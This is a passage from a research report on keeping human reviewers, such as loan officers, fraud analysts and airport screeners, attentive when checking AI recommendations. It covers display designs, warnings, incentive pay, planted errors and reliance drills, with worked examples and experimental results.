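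Suppose the officer must record her own estimate of the bakery's risk, 6%, before she sees the model's 12%. She may still settle on 9% and refuse the loan, but she will know that her estimate supported lending and the model's did not. If she had seen the 12% first, she might never have noticed the disagreement. The bank could require a phone call to the borrower whenever the two estimates support different decisions. It would also have a record of her first judgements, which it needs to calculate the stricter measures of reliance.

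Answering first doesn't stop people from following bad advice. In Berger and colleagues' pooled data, people who answered first sometimes switched to a wrong answer from the AI, and they often kept their own wrong answer when the AI was right. Committing to an answer may have made them less willing to change it, but the pooled data can't show this because they include no comparison group that saw the AI's answer first.

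*Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) made that comparison with loan specialists. In a random tenth of cases, the specialists saw the AI's output before the loan application instead of after. In a separate random tenth, they did not have to give an estimate until they had seen both. Neither change systematically affected their decisions. This is the most relevant evidence for a bank, but these specialists mostly gave the AI too little weight, so an early estimate had little over-reliance to prevent.

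Making people ask for the AI's answer looks less promising than making them commit to their own. In Marcoccia and colleagues' film quiz, people were about equally unwilling to say "I don't know" whether the AI's advice appeared automatically or on request.

How much an estimate or a wait slows reviewers depends on how long each case already takes. Writing down an estimate adds almost no time to a half-hour interview with a borrower. Fraud analysts spend about a minute on each payment, so a 30-second wait would cut the number they can review by a third. A reviewer in a hurry can also type any number just to unlock the score.

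### Explanations

An explanation often just makes the AI's answer more persuasive, when it should help the reviewer notice bad reasoning. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, cite studies in which explanations increased over-reliance. They also cite a 2024 meta-analysis that found explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. In the experiments with fraud analysts, explanations likewise made the analysts more confident without improving their performance.

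An experiment in *From Text to Trust* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) suggests a reason. Participants predicted whether people earned over $50,000 a year, or whether defendants would reoffend, with advice from a simple model that was right 76% of the time on income and 62% on reoffending. GPT-4, a language model, wrote a short analysis of how each fact about the person might have led to the simple model's prediction. For example, it wrote that one person's ten years of education might be slightly too few for a high-earning job. Some participants saw these analyses all at once, some one at a time, and some not at all. The analyses did not significantly improve participants' accuracy.

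GPT-4 had no access to the model's actual reasoning and was instructed to explain how each fact could support the prediction, whatever it was. It therefore argued for wrong predictions as readily as for right ones. If the arguments are equally convincing in both cases, they aren't evidence that the model is right, and a reviewer who treats them as evidence will only become more confident in every recommendation.

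Li and colleagues then wrote a program that chose which analyses to show. It learned from earlier participants how each kind of analysis changed people's decisions, and picked the ones it predicted would lead to a correct decision. This made people more accurate and less likely to follow wrong advice, while showing them fewer analyses. But a program needs an estimate of the right answer to steer people towards it. A bank could use that estimate more directly, by correcting the model's recommendation or marking it as doubtful.

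Explanations are more useful when they make an answer quicker to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 731 people who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check. People seem to decide whether checking is worth the effort, so an explanation that takes as much work to follow as doing the task changes little.

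Some invented figures show how this might work for a fraud analyst. Suppose the AI is wrong on 5% of payments, a missed error costs €100 and a wrong objection costs €20. An analyst who checks a payment catches 80% of errors and wrongly rejects 1% of correct outputs. Each check is then worth

$$0.05 \times 0.8 \times 100 - 0.95 \times 0.01 \times 20 = €3.81.$$

If a proper check takes €6 of her time, she should skip it. But if the explanation directs her to one fact she can confirm for €1, and she catches just as many errors that way, she should check every payment.

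"Sales from March to May were 40% below last year's" is more useful to the officer than "Weak recent performance," which gives her nothing to test. With the sales figure, she can ask what happened at the bakery in March. The disclosed reasons in Wang and colleagues' loan experiment may have helped in a similar way, by giving evaluators something specific to question.

### Showing how sure the AI is

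Showing reviewers the AI's confidence could help them decide where to spend their time. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested this with 1,501 people, who each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web, and they saw an AI's calibrated estimate of the probability that each statement was true.

Participants were right on 73.5% of statements and would have been right on 73.3% if they had copied the AI, but they and the AI did well on different statements. When the AI's estimate was 50%, participants were right 62% of the time, so their own knowledge and research added a lot. When the AI's estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to copy it.

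Participants spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when its estimate was 50%. This was mostly a sensible use of time rather than a sign of over-reliance, and the researchers estimate that spending less time made people's own information only slightly less precise. The bigger problem was that people rejected confident AI estimates that were right.

The researchers traced this almost entirely to people's overconfidence in themselves, because people gave the AI's estimates about the right weight but gave their own information too much. Of the statements they called definitely true, 16% were false, and of those they called definitely false, 29% were true. This differs from the explanation in the radiology study, which was that people gave the AI too little weight. If the overconfidence finding also holds for loan officers, showing them more evidence that the model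 is accurate will not stop their bad overrides.

In lending, a bank also has to be careful about which kind of certainty it displays. A 12% risk of default means 88% confidence that the bakery will repay, which sounds high, but the bank's limit is an 8% risk, so the recommendation to refuse is a fairly close call. The model may also have seen few businesses like this one, in which case the true risk could easily be 6% or 20%. An officer deciding whether to ring the bakery needs to know how close the call is and how much data the estimate is based on, and she can't learn either from the 88% figure.

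### Showing less of the score

A bank could instead show the reviewer only whether the AI's percentage score is above or below a carefully chosen cut-off. Dreyfuss and Hoong call this calibrated coarsening. A reviewer who combined her own judgement with the AI's perfectly would do best with the full score, but one who gives the AI the wrong weight may do better with less information.

To see why, suppose a bank should lend whenever the chance of repayment is above 50%, and an officer knows nothing about applicants that the model doesn't. She should follow the score, but she averages it with her own estimate. Suppose also that scores above 50% average 80%, and scores below 50% average 25%. If she sees only "above 50%" or "below 50%", she averages her estimate with 80% or 25%.

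| AI's score | Her own estimate | After seeing the score | After seeing only "above" or "below" | Right decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 40% | 47.5%, refuse | 60%, lend | Lend |
| 40% | 70% | 55%, lend | 47.5%, refuse | Refuse |
| 95% | 15% | 55%, lend | 47.5%, refuse | Lend |

In the first two rows, the simpler message corrects her decision. It groups a borderline score of 55% with much higher ones, which makes the case for lending look stronger and offsets the weight she gives her own opinion. In the third row, it hurts because she can't see that the model is nearly certain. With the simpler message, she follows the model whenever her own estimate is between 20% and 75%. The simpler message helps overall if cases like the first two are more common than cases like the third.

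The next step is to choose the cut-off. If a repaid loan earns $b$ and a default loses $c$, someone who knew only the AI's score, $p$, should lend when $pb > (1-p)c$. The cut-off is therefore

$$t = \frac{c}{b+c}.$$

If the gain and the loss are equal, $t$ is 50%. The bakery's bank lends only when the risk of default is below 8%, so its cut-off is a 92% chance of repayment. This implies that a default costs the bank 11.5 times what a repaid loan earns.

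Dreyfuss and Hoong show that this is approximately the best single cut-off, under conditions they think are common. Moving the cut-off changes which applicants the message favours. It also changes how readily officers follow the message, because "above 70%" is a stronger endorsement than "above 50%". If a small move barely changes how readily officers follow the message, and the cases in which they follow it are typical of all cases, the bank gains little by moving the cut-off away from $t$. The bank can use this rule without knowing which bias its officers have.

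To test this, Dreyfuss and Hoong recruited 149 loan officers, underwriters and processors in the United States, with an average of 12 years' experience. Each judged real past applications to the lender Home Credit, using the applicant's age, income, time in their job, loan terms and three credit scores. After ten practice decisions, each specialist made ten decisions with each of five displays, in random order, and earned 10 cents for each correct decision. Approving a good loan and refusing a bad one paid the same, so the theory's cut-off was 50%.

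| What the specialists saw | Right decisions |
| --- | --- |
| Application only | 67.8% |
| Application and the AI's percentage | 69.8% |
| Application and whether the percentage was above 30% | 68.8% |
| Application and whether it was above 50% | 73.8% |
| Application and whether it was above 70% | 66.6% |

The 50% message beat the full percentage by 4 points and the application alone by 6. Specialists averaged 42.6 seconds per application with it, about 7% less than with the full percentage. It mainly helped them approve good borrowers they would otherwise have refused, especially when they were unsure. The cut-offs of 30% and 70% did no better than the full percentage, so simplifying the score wasn't enough on its own.

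Dreyfuss and Hoong registered their prediction in advance, which makes a chance finding less likely, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The 4-point advantage has a margin of error of more than 3 points either way, and it falls to 2.9 points in an analysis that adjusts for differences between the applications.

Some specialists might do better with a different cut-off. Dreyfuss and Hoong modelled how each specialist combined the AI's advice with their own opinion. They predicted that 55% of specialists would do best with a cut-off of 50%, 30% with a cut-off of 70%, and 15% with a cut-off of 30%. Using the same model, they predicted that personal cut-offs would add another 2.5 points of accuracy. But each person made only ten decisions on each display, so what looks like a personal trait could easily be luck. Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025) registered a trial of personal cut-offs with 200 to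 300 loan staff, *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, but the registration lists no results, so the extra gain is still only a prediction.

Letting reviewers choose their own display may not work either. Of the specialists who had scored highest with one of the yes-or-no messages, only 31% chose that kind of message, and half chose the full percentage.

### When hiding the score is a mistake

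The AI had every fact in the application, so the specialists in this experiment had no information that it lacked. Following its score every time would have given 82% accuracy, 8 points more than the specialists reached with the best display. A lender in that position makes more accurate decisions without a reviewer, and would want coarsening only if it needed a person to decide for some other reason.

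The officer who knows about the roadworks, however, may reasonably conclude that three bad months explain why the bakery exceeds the 8% limit if she sees that its risk is 12%. If she sees only "above 8%", she can't tell the bakery from a business with a 40% risk, which roadworks couldn't explain. So the simpler message may discourage the overrides that make her useful.

The fact-checking experiment supports showing the full score to people who have information of their own. Let $V(x)$ be the share of statements that people judge correctly when they see an AI estimate of $x$. Suppose that instead of showing estimates of $x_1$ and $x_2$ on two statements, the AI shows their average on both. This can't improve accuracy if

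$$V\!\left(\frac{x_1+x_2}{2}\right) \le \frac{V(x_1)+V(x_2)}{2}.$$

The inequality holds for every pair when the curve of $V$ bends upwards, like a bowl, which is roughly the shape Agarwal and colleagues found. They then tested the prediction on new participants. When people had to judge every statement, they did best with the full estimate. They did about as well with a three-level "stoplight", and significantly worse with no AI.

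Dreyfuss and Hoong point out that this method assumes people respond only to the probability that the AI's message implies. That assumption fails when the person and the AI rely on the same facts, as in the loan experiment. In the fact-checking experiment, people could look things up and their judgements overlapped little with the AI's, so the results are compatible. A yes-or-no message suits an officer who rereads the accounts the model used, but an officer who interviews the borrower probably needs the full score.

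Braghieri (2026), in *Paternalistic Information Design*, applies the idea to AI-assisted lending and shows theoretically that simplifying information sometimes necessarily gives up part of its value. He also finds that redesigning information helps a biased person least in the decisions where the information is worth most to an unbiased one.

### Warnings

A warning is the easiest way to make reviewers more suspicious. Vicente and Matute tested warnings in three experiments about an invented disease. Participants decided whether tissue in a picture was diseased by judging whether it had more dark or light cells. An AI recommended an answer for 60 pictures and was wrong on ten, always those with one particular mix of colours. Participants then judged 25 more pictures without the AI.

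In the first experiment, some of the 175 students were told that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. The second and third, with 198 and 243 people recruited online, used a general warning that AI systems are fallible and can be biased. The table shows how often people misjudged the kind of picture the AI got wrong.

| Experiment | With AI, warned | With AI, not warned | AI switched off, warned | AI switched off, not warned |
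| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 13% | 29% | 7% | 19% |
| 2 | 17% | 30% | 14% | 28% |
| 3 | 32% | 35% | 15% | 24% |

Warnings reduced copied errors in the first two experiments, but in the third they had no significant effect while the AI was on. People in the third experiment who never had the AI's help misjudged only 4% of these pictures. The AI helped with some other pictures, but across all 60, people with the AI made errors on about 6%, compared with about 3% for people without it.

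Vicente and Matute conclude from the third experiment that the warning still protected people after the AI was gone. Once the AI was removed, people who had not been warned did significantly worse than those who never had AI, while people who had been warned did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other, so the evidence is weak.

The wording of a warning may matter. In the first experiment, another group learned that 80% of the AI's recommendations were correct, which is equivalent to saying that 20% were wrong. They misjudged 20% of the pictures the AI got wrong and did not differ significantly from either of the other groups. A bank has little to lose by telling officers that a model is wrong on one file in 20 instead of right on 95%, but the change probably won't help much.

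People learned from these warnings that the AI made mistakes, but not which pictures it was likely to get wrong. All of its mistakes were on one kind of picture, so a warning about that kind might have worked better. If a bank's records show that its model is less accurate on shops whose trade was interrupted, the bank could tell its officers so. A general warning gives the officer no more reason to question the bakery's score than any other score.

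### Highlighted passages

Highlighting shows reviewers where to look. The consulting firm Accenture and researchers at MIT tested it on 140 Accenture research professionals, who had 70 hours to produce two executive summaries from ChatGPT's output. According to Stackpole's *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, purple marked text that matched the user's prompt, internal databases or public information, and orange marked statements that might be untrue. Blue text below the answer listed things from the prompt that ChatGPT had left out.

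One group saw highlighting in all three colours, another saw only possible errors and omissions highlighted, and the third saw no highlighting. *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024) reports that people who saw all three colours found more errors and omissions but took longer. The two-colour version gave the best balance of accuracy and time. *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors*, an article by the experimenters in MIT Sloan Management Review, also reports that some added friction made people more accurate without making them significantly slower.

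The direction of these results is believable, but Stackpole and Chakraborty give no effect sizes, so a bank can't tell whether the benefit would cover the cost. Accenture, where Chakraborty is chief responsible AI officer, also developed the tool.

Participants with highlighting were no more likely than the others to say they had become more aware of the types of error to look for. This is poor evidence of overconfidence, although Chakraborty and an MIT researcher interviewed by Stackpole both interpret it that way. The question didn't cover how many errors people thought they had caught, and those with highlighting may have recognised that the tool was finding the errors for them.

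The list of omissions is the most useful idea here for banks. A loan officer who edits an AI's credit memo would be less likely to make omission errors if she also had a list of facts in the file that the memo leaves out.

Highlighting may lead people to stop reading whatever isn't marked. Suppose an officer catches half of all errors without highlighting. With it, she catches 80% of the marked errors but only 20% of the unmarked ones. If the tool marks 70% of errors, she catches 62% of all errors. If it marks only 40%, she catches 44%, fewer than she would without highlighting. Purple highlighting could add to this problem by making text look safe. A bank testing such a tool should therefore plant some errors that the tool doesn't mark and count how many reviewers miss.

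### Matching the display to the reviewer

A display that makes people defer more can raise accuracy while worsening over-reliance. Suppose a model makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 50 are wrong, and an overconfident officer overrides 20 of the wrong ones and 190 of the right ones. If a yes-or-no message halves both figures, she makes 95 fewer bad overrides and catches 10 fewer errors. She gets 85 more decisions right overall, but she accepts 80% of the wrong recommendations, up from 60%. The bank gains unless a missed error costs more than 9.5 times as much as a bad override.

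Her colleague already trusts the model and overrides only 10 wrong recommendations and 10 right ones. If the same message halves both numbers, he makes 5 fewer bad overrides and catches 5 fewer errors. His accuracy stays the same, but the bank loses money if missed errors cost more than bad overrides. A bank that gave everyone the new display and looked only at average accuracy would count it as a success for both officers.

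| What the reviewer does | Display to try | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overrides good recommendations without any extra information | Yes-or-no message at the bank's own limit | Hides how close the call was |
| Overrides too often but sometimes has soft information | Full score, with reasons she can check | Reasons may only add confidence |
| Accepts the AI's answer without forming a view | Own estimate first, and a further check if the two differ | Takes time, and may make her stubborn |
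| Checks carefully but in the wrong places | Highlighted doubts and a list of omissions | Draws attention away from unmarked errors |

The first row has the strongest evidence because Dreyfuss and Hoong tested that display on loan specialists. The other rows rest mostly on experiments with lay people or on reasoning about how each display works.

One person may need more than one of these. People in the fact-checking experiment trusted their own information too much and also put in less effort when the AI was confident. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, training that corrected people's self-confidence reduced under-reliance but not over-reliance. Before choosing a display, a bank should use cases with known outcomes to work out each reviewer's rates of under-reliance and over-reliance, then check afterwards that the new display hasn't improved one by worsening the other.

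## Can pay and planted errors keep reviewers attentive?

Pay can make reviewers more careful, but rewarding them for accuracy becomes very expensive when the AI is rarely wrong. A bank could instead plant known errors among the real cases and pay reviewers for catching them. The cost would not depend on how good the AI is. Airports already plant errors, and experiments suggest that this helps people find errors like the planted ones but not other kinds.

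### Why rewarding accuracy gets expensive

In 2025, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School named this problem the human-AI contracting paradox. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, study it with a simple model. For each case, a reviewer chooses an effort level $e$ from 0 (accepting the AI's output unread) to 1. The AI is wrong with probability $p$, and she corrects an error with probability $q(e)$. Effort costs her $c(e)$. The bank can't observe her effort, so it pays her $R$ for each correct final output.

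In the simplest version, $q(e) = e$ and $c(e) = e^2/2$. Half effort catches half of the errors, and each extra bit of effort costs her more than the last. The final output is wrong only if the AI errs and she misses it, so her expected payoff per case is

$$R\,[1 - p(1-e)] - \tfrac{1}{2}e^2.$$

A little more effort raises her expected reward at the rate $Rp$ and her costs at the rate $e$. She stops where the two are equal:

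$$e = Rp.$$

If the bank wants her to catch half the errors, $R$ must be $0.5/p$. That is 50 units per correct output when the AI is wrong on 1% of cases, and 500 when it is wrong on 0.1%. Her effort costs her only 0.125 units per case, so the bank pays nearly all of the money for outputs that the AI got right without her.

The bank also gets less in return as the AI improves. At a 1% error rate, it pays about 49,750 units per 1,000 cases and she catches 5 errors, or roughly 10,000 units for each error caught. At 0.1%, it pays about a million units for each one.

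In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon recommends making errors easier to check. If checking takes the reviewer half as much effort, the bank can halve the reward, but it still has to pay ten times as much when errors become ten times rarer.

According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's own publication, a rational firm might therefore delay adopting a better AI, let the AI decide alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. Athey, Bryan and Gans had earlier reached a similar conclusion in a theoretical paper, *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. In their model, an employer who wants people to make an effort is more likely to spend less on making the AI reliable.

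### How general is the problem?

Yin and colleagues prove that the problem doesn't depend on these particular formulas. They assume that each additional unit of the reviewer's effort is at least as hard as the last and catches no more errors than the last did, and that full effort catches every error. They also assume that she knows $p$ and $q(e)$, and that she never makes a correct output wrong.

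If she is indifferent to risk and her pay rises linearly with the number of correct outputs, her average pay must grow at least in proportion to $1/p$. Spot checks don't help, because if the bank checks only one output in ten, the reward for each checked output must be ten times as large.

For any rule that pays more when more outputs are right, however complicated, Yin and colleagues derive a weaker bound:

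$$\text{average pay} \ge \mu^{-1}\!\left(C \log \frac{1}{p}\right).$$

Here $\mu$ converts money into its value to the reviewer, and $C$ depends on how much effort the bank wants. If she is indifferent to risk, this minimum rises by only half when the error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%.

The proof requires a single pay rule that works at every error rate, but a bank can change its rule when the AI improves. Suppose the AI is wrong on 0.1% of cases, and the bank pays a reviewer 824 units for each batch of 1,000 cases whose final outputs are all correct. Her best choice is to make half effort, which gives her a 61% chance of earning the bonus, compared with 37% if she makes no effort. Her average pay is then about 0.50 units per case instead of 500. But 39% of the time, she reviews 1,000 cases and earns nothing.

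The bank could also pay a bounty for each real error she corrects. With a bounty of 500 units and a 0.1% error rate, she would work at about half effort. She would seldom earn the bounty, so it would cost the bank only 0.25 units per case on average. Yin and colleagues don't work out either option, but both follow from their model. The bounty falls outside their proofs, which cover only pay that depends on whether the final output is right, regardless of who got it right.

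Their model also rules out fines. Fining the reviewer 50 units for each error she missed would affect her effort exactly as much as paying her 50 for each correct output, but few people would take a job with such fines.

### Paying for planted errors

Yin and colleagues' own solution is to plant errors, which they call sentinel tasks. Suppose 5% of the cases carry a planted error, and the reviewer earns 10 units for each one she catches. She can't tell which cases these are without checking, so she makes the same effort on all of them. Her expected payoff is

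$$0.05 \times 10 \times e - \tfrac{1}{2}e^2,$$

which is highest at $e = 0.5$. The average bonus is $0.05 \times 0.5 \times 10 = 0.25$ units per case. In general, if a share $\rho$ of cases carry planted errors and each catch earns $b$, her effort satisfies

$$\rho\,\mu(b)\,q'(e) = c'(e).$$

The AI's error rate doesn't appear in this equation, so the bank can keep the bonus fixed as the AI improves. The table compares four ways to get half effort from a risk-neutral reviewer.

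| What earns the reward | Reward at 1% and 0.1% error rates | Average pay per case | What the bank must find out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each correct output | 50, then 500 | 49.75, then 499.75 | Whether each output was right |
| A batch with no errors (100 cases, then 1,000) | 82, then 824 | 0.50 at both | Whether every output in the batch was right |
| Each real error corrected | 50, then 500 | 0.25 at both | Whether each correction was right |
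| Each planted error caught | 10 at both | 0.25 at both | Nothing, since it planted the errors |

A bounty on real errors costs no more than a bonus for planted ones, but the bonus provides steadier pay. A reviewer who handles 200 cases a month would earn an average of 50 units a month under either rule. With the bonus, she would earn this by catching about five planted errors a month. With the bounty, if the AI is wrong on 0.1% of cases, she would earn 500 units about once every ten months, which may be too rare to hold her attention.

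Planted errors also spare the bank from deciding which real corrections were right, which is hard to do for a single loan.

Besides paying the bonus, the bank needs someone to make the planted errors, and reviewers spend about 5% of their time on cases whose answers it already knows. Yin and colleagues tested their full method, which also chooses which cases to send to people, in simulations of workers labelling data. It cut the budget needed for a given precision by roughly 70% to 80%, but the simulated workers responded to bonuses as the model predicts, and real workers may not.

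### Overconfident reviewers

Overconfidence violates the assumption that the reviewer knows the AI's error rate and her own ability to catch errors. Yin and colleagues don't study overconfidence, but a small extension of their model shows what effect it would have.

Suppose the AI is wrong on 1% of cases, but the reviewer believes it is wrong on only 0.5%, perhaps because she never hears about the errors she misses. If the bank pays her 50 units for each correct output, she chooses an effort of $50 \times 0.005 = 0.25$, half of what the bank wanted. Planted errors solve this problem, because her effort then depends on how many errors the bank plants, and the bank can tell her that number.

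Planted errors don't stop a reviewer from overrating her own skill. Suppose she believes that half effort catches every error, when it actually catches half of them. She will never make more than half effort, whatever the bonus, because she thinks extra effort wouldn't catch anything more. With a bonus of 16 units, a reviewer who knew her own ability would choose 80% effort and catch 80% of the errors, but the overconfident reviewer would still catch only 50%.

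When the bonus is small, the same overconfidence makes her work harder. With a bonus of 4 units, a reviewer who knows her ability chooses an effort of 0.2. An overconfident reviewer chooses 0.4, because she thinks each bit of effort catches twice as many errors as it does. A bank therefore can't tell from a reviewer's effort alone whether she overrates her skill.

But the bank can show her how many planted errors she missed. If she expected to catch all ten and caught five, she has good evidence that her checks are too quick. This may not change her mind, since the programmers in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment stayed about as confident after seeing their results.

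### Do people respond to bonuses?

Experiments on pay have had mixed results. People in Shaw and Nave's experiment rejected more of ChatGPT's wrong answers when they received both pay and immediate feedback, but a bonus for the most accurate 10% had no meaningful effect in Beck and colleagues' experiment. Such a bonus may motivate few people, because those who think they can't win have no reason to try harder, and overconfident people may think they are already winning.

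*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) argues that over-reliance comes largely from incentives that don't make thinking worth the effort. In its model, people defer to the AI even when their own judgement would be better, especially if checking is hard or the rewards are low. In its experiment, bonuses that changed dynamically and targeted over-reliance more closely improved the joint decisions of people and AI. However, the work became more mentally demanding, and people completed fewer tasks. People also relied less on the AI in some cases where its judgement was better than theirs.

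A fraud team could therefore pay for more careful reviews and end up with a longer queue. It should count the alerts analysts clear, as well as the errors they catch, before deciding whether a bonus has worked.

### False threats at airports

The best field evidence on planted errors comes from airport security. Threat image projection inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The idea is older than airport screening, and Schwaninger and Wales trace it to a 1964 remark by Donald Broadbent about radar operators and industrial inspectors. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries now require threat image projection.

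The system typically plants threats in 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener suspects a prohibited item, she presses a button and immediately learns whether the system planted a threat in that bag. If it did, she checks the bag again without the false image. If not, staff search the bag. In the European Union, screeners whose scores fall below a threshold need extra training.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, tested whether these scores reflect real ability. They analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners saw over four years at a European airport. They compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security.

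Screeners found 79% of the real items. A screener whose score on planted threats was one standard deviation higher had about 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test, which would raise a 79% chance to about 85%. Scores on planted threats therefore help predict how well a screener finds real ones. But screeners found a larger share of planted threats than real ones, so a screener who catches 90% of planted threats probably catches fewer than 90% of real ones.

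All the screeners in this study worked with the system, so the study can't show whether planting threats made them more attentive. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites research in which screeners detected more threats at airports that had adopted the system than at airports that hadn't. The airports may have differed in other ways, such as training or staffing.

### Do planted errors help people find real ones?

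The same paper reports four laboratory experiments that tested this directly. In the third, 32 students searched for a T or an O among Ls and Qs. In one block, they searched 150 ordinary displays. In another, the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that always contained a target, and told the students after each of these whether they had found it. Students found 68.0% of the targets in the ordinary displays when there were no planted displays and 75.6% when there were. In the fourth experiment, 81 students found 68.7% without planted displays and 74.4% with them. False alarms didn't rise significantly in either experiment.

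The benefit depended on which letter the researchers planted. In the second experiment, students who saw only one of the two letters planted found more real examples of that letter, but no more of the other. Eye tracking in the third experiment may explain this, since people looked first at shapes that resembled the letter planted most often. They didn't inspect more shapes before giving up, although people in the other experiments took longer to decide that a display contained no target.

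If a bank planted errors only in figures copied from the accounts, its officers might get better at catching wrong figures without becoming more likely to ask why a bakery had a bad quarter.

Feedback helped, but even when nobody told students whether they had found the target, planted displays helped them find the letter the researchers planted most often. The students seem to have learned from these displays that the letter was common.

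These experiments support the idea that planted errors help people notice similar errors, but they don't show that planting a few is enough. The planted displays made up a quarter of the block, far more than the 1% to 4% at airports, and a fifth of the ordinary displays already contained a target. The experiments also don't support Yin and colleagues' claim that a bonus for catching planted errors is enough to sustain effort, because the students received course credit instead of a bonus for each catch.

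### Planted errors that reviewers recognise

In Yin and colleagues' model, a reviewer's effort on a case depends on how likely she thinks it is to contain a planted error. If she puts that chance at 4% instead of 5% for ordinary cases, her effort on them falls from 0.5 to 0.4. If she can recognise every planted error without checking the case, she has no reason to check the others, and her effort on them falls to zero.

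Screeners sometimes recognise that a threat was planted. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 professional screeners search 600 images with planted threats from an airport's system, along with images that contained no threat. The threat looked artificial in about one in six of the planted images, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. These badly aligned threats were easier to find, but the effect was small. Riz à Porta and colleagues estimate that, without them, the airport's miss rate for planted threats would have risen from 11.7% to 12.8%.

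Reviewers may also memorize the planted errors. At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, screeners found more planted threats as the years passed. They may have become more skilled or seen the same images too often.

A bank could make planted errors by altering correct AI outputs or by reusing past errors that reviewers corrected. Past errors look more natural because the AI really made them. But the bank has records only of the errors somebody caught, so the collection would leave out those everybody missed, which often include mistaken refusals. People seem to improve mainly at finding errors like the planted ones, so reusing past errors could give reviewers practice at what they already do well.

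Altered outputs can fill part of this gap. For example, the bank could take an application that the model scores at a 2% risk of default, display 14% and a recommendation to refuse, and see whether the officer notices that the accounts don't fit the score. This wouldn't test whether she looks for soft information, because she could find the error from the accounts alone. To test that, the bank would need someone to play a borrower with relevant information that isn't in the accounts, as airports send people through security with real prohibited items.

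### More false alarms and less trust

A bonus for catching planted errors can reward reviewers who read nothing. When there are only two possible decisions, a reviewer could catch every planted error by rejecting every recommendation. With the figures above, she would earn 0.5 units per case. A reviewer who made half effort would earn 0.25, or 0.125 after subtracting the effort. The bank could also track a further 5% of all cases, in which it knows the AI was right, and deduct 10 units whenever a reviewer rejects one of them, so that rejecting everything would earn nothing.

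Honest reviewers may also object more often, because planted errors make wrong outputs more common. If both mistakes are equally harmful, the best threshold for the officer with a $d'$ of 2.5 catches about 3 of the 10 real errors in 1,000 files and leads to 1 bad override. If planted errors raise the share of wrong outputs to about 6% and she adjusts her threshold to match, she catches nearly 6 of the 10 real errors but makes about 9 bad overrides. The change is worthwhile only if a missed error does about three times as much harm as a bad override.

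The students didn't raise more false alarms, but they raised very few to begin with, because it is hard to mistake an L for a T once you look at it. A reviewer can much more easily mistake a correct refusal for a wrong one. The airport data don't show whether false alarms increased either, because the system recorded only the total number of other bags that screeners rejected, and many of those broke rules on liquids or electronics.

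An officer who keeps finding planted errors may also conclude that the model is worse than it is. The bank can reduce this risk by telling her, after she decides each such case, that the error was planted.

Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who see only planted threats may assume a bag is safe when they learn from this feedback that nothing was planted. A loan officer might likewise drop a good objection after learning that the error she suspected wasn't planted. Airports need covert tests partly to remind screeners that a threat can be real.

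### Reliance drills and harm to customers

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose using planted errors in offices and hospitals. In a reliance drill, an organisation deliberately makes an AI's advice worse and checks whether someone follows it when they would have done better alone. Hunter and colleagues compare these drills to the fake phishing emails companies send to test staff, and name banks among the possible users.

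In their main example, doctors use an AI to draft emails to patients, and about one draft in a thousand contains a small but important medical mistake. If a doctor tries to send one of these drafts, the system stops it and points out the mistake. Doctors who keep missing mistakes might have to take a course. In work where a planted error would be too dangerous, such as the command of nuclear weapons, the drill should happen only in training.

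A bank would have to withdraw planted errors just as reliably. Suppose it plants errors in 5% of live cases, its reviewers miss half of them, and the system fails to withdraw one in a hundred of those they miss. One customer in every 4,000 would receive a wrong decision that the bank had created. If the AI is wrong on 0.1% of cases, reviewers working at half effort catch about one real error in every 2,000 cases, so these failures would cancel about half the benefit.

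Reusing closed cases avoids this risk, because those customers already have their decisions. This method suits fraud analysts who work mainly from recorded data. A loan officer who interviews applicants would soon notice that a reused case has no applicant to call.

Drills can harm staff too. Hunter and colleagues warn that people may become anxious about being tricked, reject too much of the AI's advice or turn to AI tools that their employer doesn't monitor. They recommend explaining the purpose of a drill afterwards and giving anyone who fails a simple warning first.

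They also outline a trial with at least 150 medical students but report no results. One group would answer questions without AI, another would have AI help, and a third would have the same help plus one or two planted errors with feedback. Comparing the groups would show whether the planted errors and feedback reduce over-reliance and whether they make students reject good advice.

### Holding individual reviewers to account

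Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores on planted threats. This is fair only if the scores reflect skill more than luck. Psychologists measure this with reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. They recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 before a score has consequences.

At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, reaching 0.8 took an average of 214 planted images per screener. If one set of planted errors has reliability $r$, a set $k$ times as large has reliability

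$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

For example, doubling the size of a set with a reliability of 0.7 raises its reliability to about 0.82. Planted errors that nearly everyone catches are less useful, because the scores differ too little to separate good reviewers from bad ones. In the last six months of the study, when screeners were catching most of the planted threats, reaching a reliability of 0.8 would have taken 324 images, and 82% of the screeners had seen fewer.

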